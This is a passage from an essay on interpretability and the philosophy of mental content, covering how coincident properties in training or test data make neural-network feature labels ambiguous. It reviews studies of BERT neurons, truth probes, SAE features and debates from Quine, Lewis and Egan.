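Someone who thinks a feature's present dispositions fix its content will say that the unit means "elephant texture" and always did. Its weights didn't change between training and the test, so it would have responded to the cat in the same way all along. On this view, the test only revealed that disposition, and the unit's response to the cat is not an error.

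Historical theories allow more answers, as they did for dogs and leads. If the source of the targets determines content, the unit has the function of indicating elephants, and its response to the cat is an error. If the response that training kept determines content, the content is again "elephant texture". If content depends only on whether training ever rewarded following one property where the other was absent, the history would leave the content open in a data set where texture and shape always occurred together.

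*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of case to labels. The paper describes a hypothetical model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to give the doctor a grammatical gender. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. We then can't tell from the training data whether a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form means "doctor" or "male". The first label suggests a biased model, while the second may be harmless. Lee and colleagues recommend an interpretation that still holds for inputs unlike the training data.

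That is good advice for anyone who wants to predict the model's translations. As a theory of content, though, it implies that a feature's present dispositions fix its content. If we always replaced a label that failed on new inputs, we would rule out error, as the crude causal theory did.

More testing won't settle what the elephant unit detects, just as it didn't for the unit that fires on either P or Q. Even with a complete log of the elephant unit's training, one person can call it an "elephant texture" detector that is right about the cat, and another can call it an "elephant" detector that is wrong about it. They disagree about which of the recorded facts set the standard of correctness, and the log doesn't show which ones do.

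In the texture experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told participants that there was "no right or wrong answer", which was reasonable because the pictures combined one animal's outline with another's skin. The 77.9 per cent of the network's answers that followed texture are therefore mistakes only by a standard from outside the experiment.

CoinRun is a better case for the historical view, because the standard is in the game's program, which rewards an agent for reaching the coin wherever it is and gives nothing to an agent that runs past it. The agents trained with 2 per cent of levels randomised also come close to the test that a defender of Dretske could propose for the fox, which was to ask what training would have done if the two properties had not coincided. In CoinRun, it would have favoured the coin. But this is a fact about the reward and about other agents with different weights,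 so someone who thinks present dispositions fix content can accept it and still say that nothing inside the original agent was ever about the coin.

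## Experiments in which two properties coincide in the labelling data

A label can be wrong even when the network distinguishes two properties, because the interpreter's inputs never separated them. Suppose developers trained a network on many dogs without leads and leads without dogs, and it contains the unit with weights (0.9, 0.1), which detects dogs. If an interpreter studies this unit with photographs in which every dog is on a lead, "dog" and "lead" will fit it equally well. This is easier to fix than coextension in training, since the interpreter only needs different photographs. But the interpreter first has to suspect that the collection is missing something, which is hard to do when the label fits well.

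### One neuron with three labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that relying on a single collection of text can be badly misleading. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages chosen for a question-answering task, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's 768 activations at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They treated each of the 768 as a neuron and read the sentences that activated it most.

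On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of a song. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium in 2006. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. The weights were the same throughout, so only the choice of text collection could explain the difference.

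Many other neurons behaved similarly. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether these were the ten that most activated a neuron or ten chosen at random. Two annotators read each set, and both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. But the pattern often changed with the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Randomly chosen directions had patterns in 82 per cent of their sets, about the same as neurons, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a direction is a natural unit of the network.

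Bolukbasi and colleagues favour a mostly geometrical explanation. Sentences from the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and sentences on similar topics lie close together within each region. The ten sentences from a source that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. Suppose sentences about songs in one source score about 3 along some direction, those about cooking 1 and those about sport −2, while in another source sentences about battles score 2.8 and those about rivers 0. An interpreter who reads the top-scoring sentences will write "songs" for the first source and "battles" for the second, even if neither topic generally becomes more common further along the direction.

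Top-ten lists also don't show how strongly the neuron responds. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, every sentence on one list activated the neuron more than any sentence on the other, so some of the patterns came from inputs that activate the neuron only moderately.

They then looked for relations that held in every collection. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, they sorted the sentences into five groups by the neuron's activity and checked whether the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Such a trend would appear by chance about 1.7 per cent of the time. It appeared for 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron-word pairs in any single collection, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce in four collections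 at once, so some directions in BERT seem to have a stable relation to words. However, most relations that an interpreter would find in one collection don't hold in all four.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its labels may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote a particular next token, and these should do much the same thing in any context. Its top examples for each neuron also come from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest activity occurred only in one kind of text.

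### Probes for truth

Researchers often test whether a language model registers that a sentence is false by training a linear probe for truth. They train the probe on the model's activations at the end of simple statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".

In a list of simple geographical claims without the word "not", the true statements are also the ones that people commonly make and believe. Other statements have only some of these properties. If the training and held-out sets both lack such statements, testing the probe on the held-out set doesn't show that it has learned truth.

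| Statement | True | Commonly said | Commonly believed | True if we delete any "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | no | no | yes |
| Bats are blind | no | yes | yes | no |

A probe trained on statements like the first two could have learned any of the four columns. A model could produce the last column just by associating "Paris" with "France", so that column may be less contrived than it looks.

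Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes that had done well on affirmative statements generalised poorly to negated versions of them. The problem could lie in the model, since a model that handled "not" badly would have no better property for a probe to find. But if the same model answers questions about the negated statements correctly, the probe more likely learned the wrong property.

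They reported similar trouble with a method that Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2022, which doesn't use true-or-false labels at all. It takes pairs of opposite statements $x^+$ and $x^-$ and trains a probe, whose output $p$ lies between 0 and 1, to minimise

$$\bigl(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr)^2 + \min\bigl(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\bigr)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Truth satisfies both conditions because exactly one statement in each pair is true, but so does any other property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair, such as being the one most people believe. Leaving out the labels removes the annotators' mistakes from the data, but it doesn't favour truth over these other properties.

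Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations with two directions instead of one. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They model the activations as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau s\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average for the topic, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction that depends on the statement's polarity, meaning whether it is negated. The product $\tau s$ is 1 exactly when the last column of the table has "yes".

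On affirmative statements, $s$ is always 1, so $\tau$ and $\tau s$ coincide. The difference between the average true statement and the average false one is then $2(t_G + t_P)$, and a probe built from that difference has the direction $w = t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the difference between true and false is $2(t_G - t_P)$, and the probe's score for it is

$$2\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\bigl(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\bigr).$$

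If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, this is negative, so the probe scores false negations above true ones. For example, if $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 1.5)$, then ignoring $\mu$, the probe's direction is (1, 1.5). A true negation has activations (1, −1.5) and scores −1.25, while a false negation scores 1.25. The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

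If we train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the contributions of $t_P$ cancel and the difference between true and false becomes $2t_G$. In the example, a probe with that direction classifies all the statements correctly. Bürger and colleagues found this two-direction structure in several families of language model, which suggests that the distinction was available in the models but the earlier probes' training data didn't require the probes to use it. Adding negations means that truth no longer coincides with the last column, but it doesn't separate truth from common belief, since most people know that Paris is not in Japan. To separate those, we have to include popular mistakes such as the one about bats.

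### Written explanations

An explanation in words can fail in the same way as a probe. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to some concept, and checked it against texts that referred to the concept and texts that didn't. They also intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried the concept's influence on the output. Even the explanations that had seemed most reliable had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

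An explanation is a simplified substitute for the part it describes, and interpreters use other substitutes too. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on controlled tasks, including one with balanced brackets. They then simplified the models' activations by keeping only a few directions or by sorting them into clusters. The simplified models matched the originals well on inputs like the training data and less well on inputs with a new structure. This can happen if, for example, the output is $x + 10y$ and $y$ is 0 throughout the familiar data. An interpreter can drop $y$ without losing accuracy on that data, but the simplified formula will be badly wrong when $y$ changes.

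*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE feature from Llama-3.1-8B that GPT-5 had labelled "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" A language model wrote a sentence to fit this label, about an analyst who checks some figures and signs a report, and the feature's activity on it was zero. SAEExplainer's own label mentioned film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence written to fit that label, which listed three such titles, produced an activity of 12.44, compared with a previous recorded maximum of 2.97.

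"Hates" is a third-person singular verb ending in "-s", so both labels are correct on titles such as "She Hates Paris". GPT-5's label describes something that such titles have in common, but it fails because it also covers a vast number of sentences that do not activate the feature, and a list of the feature's strongest inputs contains none of those. He et al. describe another feature, labelled as being about web development, that was inactive on a sentence about HTML but highly active on a sentence about Dart, a programming language.

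SAEExplainer is a language model that He and colleagues trained to avoid such labels. It takes a feature's direction and proposes several explanations. Another model writes texts to fit each one, and the explanation's score is the highest activity any of its texts produces. Training favours explanations with high scores over plausible ones with lower scores. He and colleagues compared labels on two layers in each of three models, measuring how well a label guides a writer model to texts that activate the feature. SAEExplainer's labels scored between 26.6 and 58.4 out of 100, while the standard labels on Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features, scored between 16.2 and 37.6. GPT-5's labels did better than the standard ones on most layers, and on one layer they beat SAEExplainer's at picking out the inputs that activate a feature.

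This training signal also favors narrow labels. It rewards a label for describing something that activates the feature strongly, but doesn't penalize it for leaving out other things that activate the feature. The same bias made "horse in daylight" beat "horse" when we scored labels by the probability of the symbol given the property. In the published example, the three titles don't show whether the feature activates only on film titles or would also activate on "She hates Paris" in a letter.

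### SAE features on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often label an SAE's features using the same data they trained it on, so that data can mislead them twice. Lee and colleagues imagine an SAE trained on text in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. It might produce a feature that seems to link the two, and an engineer might suppress that feature to reduce bias. On text without the correlation, the feature might do something else, or reducing bias might require changing different features. The underlying model could have represented profession and gender separately all along.

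In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (June 2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of leaving a whole category out of an SAE's training data. They used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories. An existing vision model turned each picture into 768 activations, and they trained SAEs on these activations, both with and without the pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. They then looked for the features, or combinations of features, that best picked out tench.

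Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected pictures that show tench) with recall (the share of tench pictures selected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues used two common kinds of SAE. In a ReLU SAE, each feature is active whenever its own score is above zero. In a Top-K SAE, only the features with the $K$ highest scores can be active on a given input.

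| | Tench in the SAE's training data | Tench held out |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The Top-K SAE reached its score with a single feature when the data included tench. Without tench, a combination of features learned from the other nine categories could still pick out many of the fish. For the ReLU SAE, this combination had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so it rarely selected anything else but missed about two fifths of the tench. Leaving out tench had almost no effect on the results for the other nine categories.

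An interpreter who had only the nine categories would have labelled each of those features with something other than tench. On a picture of a tench, their activity would then look like a string of mistakes by the network, although together they carry fairly good information about the fish. (Zhang and colleagues did use labelled tench pictures to find the combination, and tench was the easiest category to separate in the original activations, so other missing categories might do worse.)

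Zhang and colleagues also tested false alarms with artificial activations outside the range of the real ones. When these points made up 20 per cent of the test, only 2.2 per cent of them fell within the regions that the chosen Imagenette features marked out. Giving the artificial points more weight in choosing the features raised the error on real pictures from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K. They warn that points made in random directions may be easier to exclude than real inputs that resemble a known category. A fox at dusk, for example, is a much harder test of a "dog" feature than a random vector is.

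In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues looked for features that represent a word's first letter in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They used 168,964 tokens made of English letters, and 36 SAEs. For each letter, they found the features active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with that letter, then chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5 per cent of the chosen features closely matched their letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and in general the features tended to be active on tokens with the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAEs had learned something more like "the letter near the start".

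Their rule for the "b" feature shows how a test can make a label look more accurate than it is. The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A difference in how often the feature is active in the two sets can by itself produce a drop of this size. Suppose a rule catches 93 per cent of the tokens that activate a feature and wrongly includes 7 per cent of the others. If half the test tokens activate the feature, precision and F1 are both 0.93. If only 5 per cent do, the same rule includes more wrong tokens than correct ones, so its precision falls to about 0.41 and its F1 to about 0.57.

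Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, went further from ordinary text by using random sequences of tokens. They call a feature "fake" if it is active on more than a tenth of these sequences, because they take such a feature to reflect the SAE's training data more than the model. Their remedy, training the SAE on text that the model itself generates, gave a lower share of fake features in five of seven models. It didn't make SAEs more repeatable in general. In all five models where they compared self-generated text with The Pile, a large public text collection, SAEs trained with different random seeds shared fewer features when trained on the self-generated text.

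A feature that is often active on random tokens is suspect, but calling it fake assumes something about what it represents. If it represents disordered text, or some very common kind of token, it should be active on random tokens. The test detects false alarms only if the interpreter has already given the feature a label that implies it should be inactive on them.

### Text-trained features that respond to images

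Some labels remain accurate on inputs that look nothing like the labelling data. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. They trained the SAEs only on text, but the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was also active on pictures of the bridge. It was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages too.

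In English text, the bridge and the words "Golden Gate Bridge" usually occur together, so an interpreter who used only English text could hardly rule out the label "the words 'Golden Gate Bridge'". The pictures and translations present the bridge without the English words, and the feature still responded. This is better evidence than any number of further English examples would have been. The evidence concerns the SAE's training data and not the model's, since the model already related pictures to text before anyone trained an SAE on it.

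Templeton and colleagues were also unusually thorough in testing rival interpretations of a feature that was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program.

| Input | Feature | Label it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and Scheme programs | active | error in Python |
| "rihgt" in an English sentence | silent | misspelling |
| Division by zero, correctly spelled | active | misspelling in code |

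The researchers settled on "errors in code" as their interpretation of the feature. Steering also supported this interpretation. When they raised the feature's activity on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they set it far below zero on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have had without the fault. They caution that the feature may not cover every kind of code error, and they suspect the model has many features for different kinds.

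There is less evidence about hits than about false alarms. Templeton and colleagues picked four features that were easy to interpret and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples for each, to check whether the concept was present when the feature was active. Strong activity almost always matched the label, but weak activity was less specific. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers found it much harder to measure how often a feature is active when its concept is present, because they had no unbiased way to produce texts about a concept. The bridge feature was active on a few pictures of the bridge, so it can respond to pictures, but this doesn't show how often it misses one.

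Templeton and colleagues describe images as "dramatically off-distribution" for the SAE and see the result as cause for optimism. They also call these observations very preliminary and warn against inferring too much from them. They are cautious because developers who want to use interpretability to argue that a model will be safe after release need to know that the labels will still hold on inputs unlike those used to find them. A few successes don't establish that for millions of features.

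### Testing rival labels

These studies suggest that, before trusting a label, an interpreter should list the other properties that could explain the same examples, build inputs that have some of these properties without the others, and report how well each label predicts the feature's activation on them. For the film-title feature, five kinds of input separate four labels. The entries below show which inputs should activate the feature if the label is right and the network makes no mistakes.

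| Input | Verb in "-s" | "Hates" | Film title | "Hates" in a film title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She Hates Paris", a film | active | active | active | active |
| "She Loves Paris", a film | active | silent | active | silent |
| "She hates Paris", in a letter | active | active | silent | silent |
| "She loves Paris", in a letter | active | silent | silent | silent |
| "The Road to Paris", a film | silent | silent | active | silent |

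A label's hit rate is the share of inputs it covers that activate the feature, and its false-alarm rate is the share of inputs it doesn't cover that activate the feature anyway. Suppose we test 100 inputs of each kind and the feature is active on 95, 10, 60, 0 and 2 of them, in the order of the table. (These numbers are invented.)

| Label | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb in "-s" | 41 | 2 |
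| "Hates" | 78 | 4 |
| Film title | 36 | 30 |
| "Hates" in a film title | 95 | 18 |

Someone who reported only hits would choose the last label, and someone who reported only false alarms would choose the first. Reporting both makes "Hates" look like a reasonable compromise and shows that neither of the two best labels is quite right.

The list of rivals can still be too short. In these inputs, "hates" is capitalized in every film title and lowercase in every letter, so the test doesn't separate "film title" from "capital letter". An interpreter who noticed this could add a letter containing "SHE HATES PARIS" and a list of film titles in lowercase. Nobody can be sure of having thought of every rival, which is a good reason to publish the inputs along with the label.

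The interpreter should also report the rates for each kind of input separately, because the combined rates depend on how many inputs of each kind were included. If we used 900 letters with "hates" instead of 100, and the feature was again active on 60 per cent of them, the false-alarm rate for "'Hates' in a film title" would rise from 18 to 46 per cent even though the feature hadn't changed.

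## Content when nothing breaks the tie

Take the unit that fires when $0.6p + 0.6q \ge 0.5$, and let $p$ record a dog in the picture and $q$ a lead. Suppose the training pictures always showed both or neither, nobody recorded what the annotators were looking for, and the later layers learned only from the same pictures. Even if we know everything about what makes the unit fire, how training shaped it and how the network uses it, "dog", "lead" and "dog or lead" all remain possible labels.

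An interpreter could look for a constraint outside the network, accept that the content is indeterminate, or choose the content based on the purpose of the explanation. Philosophers have defended all three options, mostly in response to a tie that is even harder to break than this one.

### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist visiting a people whose language nobody has translated. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, so the linguist translates the word as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the animal. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at parts of one. Quine argued that the speakers' behaviour doesn't determine a single correct translation, because a linguist could translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit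 part" and still fit that behaviour by changing the translation of other words, such as "same".

In a comment on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that no causal or function-based theory of content can settle whether a mental state represents cows or undetached cow parts, because whatever relation the theory proposes between the state and cows also holds between the state and those parts.

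Fodor replied in *The Elm and the Expert* that inference can separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part". He proposed testing which predicates a thinker treats as compatible. Nothing is both a rabbit and a tail, but a rabbit's tail is both an undetached rabbit part and a tail. So if someone refuses to say that anything is both "gavagai" and a tail, "gavagai" probably means "rabbit".

This test assumes that we already know which of the thinker's symbols means "and". A reviewer, John Lee, doubted that Fodor was entitled to assume this. In *6.756, Comments* (Abbott and Jaszczolt, 1995), a pair of letters to a linguistics mailing list, Barbara Abbott answers that Quine himself thought a translator could identify "and" by finding the word that forms compounds people assent to exactly when they assent to both components.

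But Quine's criterion covers "and" between sentences, and Fodor needs one for "and" between predicates. If we translate "gavagai" as "part of a rabbit" and the word for tail as "part of a tail", the speaker's refusal looks like a mistake, because the tip of a rabbit's tail is both. But we can also translate "is F and G" as "is part of a single thing that is both F and G". No single thing is both a rabbit and a tail, so the refusal is correct again and the translation by parts survives. Daniel Weiskopf, another commenter on Gualtiero's post, thinks the philosopher Gary Gates made a good case against Fodor's solution and its most plausible variants.

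Counting might help where compatibility doesn't. In the same discussion, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson suggests looking at how the visual system tracks objects. If one tracking signal is active when a rabbit's parts are together, and two are active when a film shows them separating, the system seems to treat the rabbit as one thing. But most features in a network only mark whether something is present in an image or text, so there is nothing to count, and "a rabbit is present" is true of exactly the same inputs as "an undetached rabbit part is present".

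### Preferring the more natural property

In the 1980s, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that some properties are better candidates for being meant than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. The better candidates are the more natural properties, and a property is natural to the extent that the things that have it really resemble one another. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. On his view, a word or thought means whatever best combines naturalness with fit to how people use it. "Undetached rabbit part" fits the use of "gavagai" as well as "rabbit" does, but it picks out a less natural property, so "gavagai" means "rabbit".

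In the discussion under Gualtiero's post, Dan Ryder combines a similar idea with the view of content as function. He argues that the most natural explanation of why selection kept our system for tracking objects mentions objects and not their undetached parts, just as physicists say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. He admits that he could be accused of begging the question, but replies that anyone who denies that some explanations are more natural than others must deny it in physics too, which would leave nothing objective for our thoughts to be about.

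That seems a fair answer to Quine's example, but it may not help with ours. Ken Aizawa points out to Ryder that a moving black ball is as much a whole object as a fly is, so a preference for whole objects can't settle which of the two a frog's detector represents. A dog and a lead are also both whole objects.

Scoring the labels for the unit with weights (0.6, 0.6) shows what naturalness would have to do. Suppose we show the unit equal numbers of pictures of a dog on a lead, a dog alone, a lead alone, and neither. "Dog or lead" correctly describes its response to all of them, while "dog" and "lead" are each right about three quarters. If we subtract a penalty $c$ from the disjunction for being less natural, its score is $1 - c$, and the single words beat it when $c$ is greater than 0.25, but they still tie with each other. To choose "dog", we have to add that dogs share an ancestry and an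 anatomy, whereas leads share little beyond their use. This reasoning wouldn't have helped if the properties had been dogs and cats.

Lewis gives no way to decide how large $c$ should be for a feature in a network. Networks also tend to learn whichever property is easier to compute, so a feature may respond to the less natural one. Lewis could answer that he never claimed that naturalness predicts what a detector responds to, and that fit with use can outweigh naturalness. But until someone separates the properties, both fit the feature's use equally well, and an interpreter who follows naturalness will label the unit with weights (0.1, 0.9) "dog" even though it fires at leads.

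### Categories that different minds share

Even if no property is natural in Lewis's sense, there may be categories that any good model of the same data has to contain. The way children learn words is some evidence that people consider only a few categories. In an earlier post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, John Wentworth and David Lorell consider a child whose visual input is a million bits. There are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort such inputs into two groups, so picking out one of them would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits. Yet children often learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must rule out most of its possible meanings before they hear it.

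Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's categories are guaranteed to be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob both model two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make the same predictions about them. Each also uses a latent variable, a hidden quantity that explains why the two observables go together. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

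$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

The first, mediation, requires $X_1$ and $X_2$ to be independent once we know $\Lambda$. The second, redundancy, requires that we can work out $\Lambda$ from either observable alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both. We can estimate it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about one portion from the details of a distant one.

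Bob may use any latent that meets the first condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent must carry everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, which includes $\Lambda$ if each of them reveals it. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, so the guarantee requires that $X_1$ alone reveal $\Lambda$. The same goes for $X_2$.

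The result also holds approximately. In a test described in the earlier post, a standard clustering program sorted about 150 irises by their measurements twice, from different starting points. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's labels left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's. This is a very small example of the convergence that would let people and networks share categories.

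But the theorem doesn't settle whether the content is "dog" or "lead". Let $X_1$ be the part of each training picture where a dog might be and $X_2$ the part where a lead might be. Either part is enough to tell whether the picture shows a dog on a lead. If the parts are otherwise unrelated, that variable is natural, and anyone who models these pictures well enough will have it. However, "there is a dog" and "there is a lead" have the same value in every picture, so they count as the same variable in the theorem.

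The proof no longer applies to a wider range of pictures, because it assumes that the two agents agree about the observables. A person who has seen dogs off the lead and a network that has seen only dogs on leads will make different predictions. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* acknowledges that Wentworth and Lorell didn't know how to allow for approximate agreement about the observables. The theorem is most informative about shared categories when the network has already seen examples that separate the properties.

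Some interpretability researchers doubt that every feature has a meaning people can understand. They reject the strong feature hypothesis, the view that a network's whole computation consists of directions that each stand for one understandable concept. A program that repeats a step may need a counter, which has a clear job but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A chess program that picks a move after searching hundreds of moves ahead may contain no part that stands for its reason. It's also unclear which concepts are the basic ones. If a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, a large enough SAE may instead produce nine features, one for each coloured shape. "Red triangle" would then be an accurate label for one of those features, even though the network doesn't represent red triangles separately.

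None of these cases refutes the view that natural properties are better candidates for content. "Number of steps completed", for example, is a good content for a counter. But the natural label for a feature may refer to something inside the network, and an interpreter who looks only for properties of the input will miss it.

### Leaving the content unsettled

Suppose we accept that there is no fact about whether the unit means "dog" rather than "lead". This differs from giving it the content "dog or lead". We can treat the unit's content the way many philosophers treat vague words, by considering each acceptable way of making it precise. The unit's firing is definitely correct if it is correct on all of them, definitely an error if it is an error on all of them, and otherwise there is no fact about whether it is an error.

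| The unit fires at | Content "dog" | Content "lead" | Content "dog or lead" | Unsettled between "dog" and "lead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on a lead | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| A dog alone | correct | error | correct | no fact |
| A lead alone | error | correct | correct | no fact |
| Neither | error | error | error | error |

On this view, some claims about error remain true. The unit with weights (0.6, 0.6) responds to a dog alone and to a lead alone. Exactly one of those responses is an error, whether the unit means "dog" or "lead", but there is no fact about which one. If we show it 100 pictures of each kind, it makes 100 errors under either meaning. With 100 dogs alone and 300 leads alone, it makes 300 errors if it means "dog" and 100 if it means "lead", so there is no fact about how many errors it makes.

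Leaving the choice between "dog" and "lead" open works only if "dog or lead" isn't one of the acceptable contents, because the unit would make no errors if that were its content. So there must be a reason to exclude the disjunction. Lewis's notion of naturalness could provide one, since a disjunction is less natural than its parts, even when neither part is more natural than the other.

Quine's pair, rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, is much less of a problem than properties that coincide only in training. No input contains a rabbit without undetached rabbit parts or the reverse, so a feature that marks their presence is right or wrong on the same inputs whichever content we assign it. We can therefore identify its errors without settling its content. When two properties coincide only in training, we can't say whether the feature is wrong on new inputs where they differ unless we settle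 its content, and those are the claims we wanted to make.

Nick Georgalis objects, in the comments on Gualtiero's post, that a representation has to represent something in particular, and that causal and function-based theories can't account for this. The objection is strongest for our own thoughts, since it is hard to believe that someone thinking about a rabbit could equally be thinking about rabbit parts. Thomson asks whether you could tell if someone swapped your perception of a rabbit for a perception of undetached rabbit parts. If not, perhaps perception has a class of equivalent contents, and only concepts need more specific content.

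Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that content needs to be only as determinate as other things that scientists test. His example is that several mathematical functions can model the same neuron, and researchers tolerate this as long as none of them misdescribes what the neuron does.

This is a good defence of indeterminacy between rabbits and rabbit parts, but "dog" and "lead" describe the unit's behaviour differently. We can still say that the network's answer was wrong. If it outputs "dog" for a picture of a lead, the answer is false because of what "dog" means in English. We can explain the error by saying that a unit that fires at leads caused it, but we can't add that the unit mistook the lead for a dog.

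### Labels chosen for a purpose

Egan thinks that an explanation of how a system works doesn't need to assign content to its states. As Heemskerk describes her view, a theory of a cognitive ability specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and steps that compute it, and the properties in the environment that reliably vary with its internal states. These are enough to explain the system's successes and its occasional failures. Content is a "gloss" that a scientist adds to show readers how the theory bears on the ability they were curious about. For example, someone who studies face recognition will say that a brain state represents faces, although it varies just as reliably with two dots above a curved line.

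Our unit shows the appeal of Egan's view. Its weights, its threshold and the facts about which pictures contain dogs and leads explain all its responses, including its response to a lead alone. "Dog" is the more helpful label for someone sorting pet photographs, and "lead" for someone sorting a shop's product photographs. On Egan's view, these two people don't contradict each other.

Heemskerk accepts the two conditions that Egan sets for content to be a working part of a theory. Scientists must use content to tell one kind of state from another, so that a change in content would be a change in the system, and a natural relation must determine it rather than the scientists' convenience. But he argues that a 2017 study of macaques by Chang and Tsao meets both. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (based on the positions of landmarks such as the hairline) and 25 for its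 appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Each face cell they recorded roughly computes a dot product,

$$a \cdot f = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_i f_i,$$

where $f$ is the face and $a$ is the cell's preferred direction. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. They compute the same kind of function, so according to Heemskerk, what distinguishes them is their content.

Egan could reply that dot products with different values of $a$ are different functions. Heemskerk answers that the values look arbitrary until we say what each one stands for in a face. Egan's theory already includes the properties that vary with the cell's activity, but he thinks this is too loose, because faces also vary with hands and hands play no part in recognising faces. He would restrict content to what the earlier parts of the system can distinguish and the later parts can read out.

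Heemskerk illustrates the restriction with "grue", a property of green things seen before 2040 and blue things seen after it. A green detector and a grue detector would respond identically until then. He adopts Karen Neander's reply that a system can detect grue only if it has something like a clock for switching colours at the right time. He adds that later parts of the system must also be able to use the difference. If a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signal treat anything above 50 as 50, the system can't read out grue even if an experimenter can.

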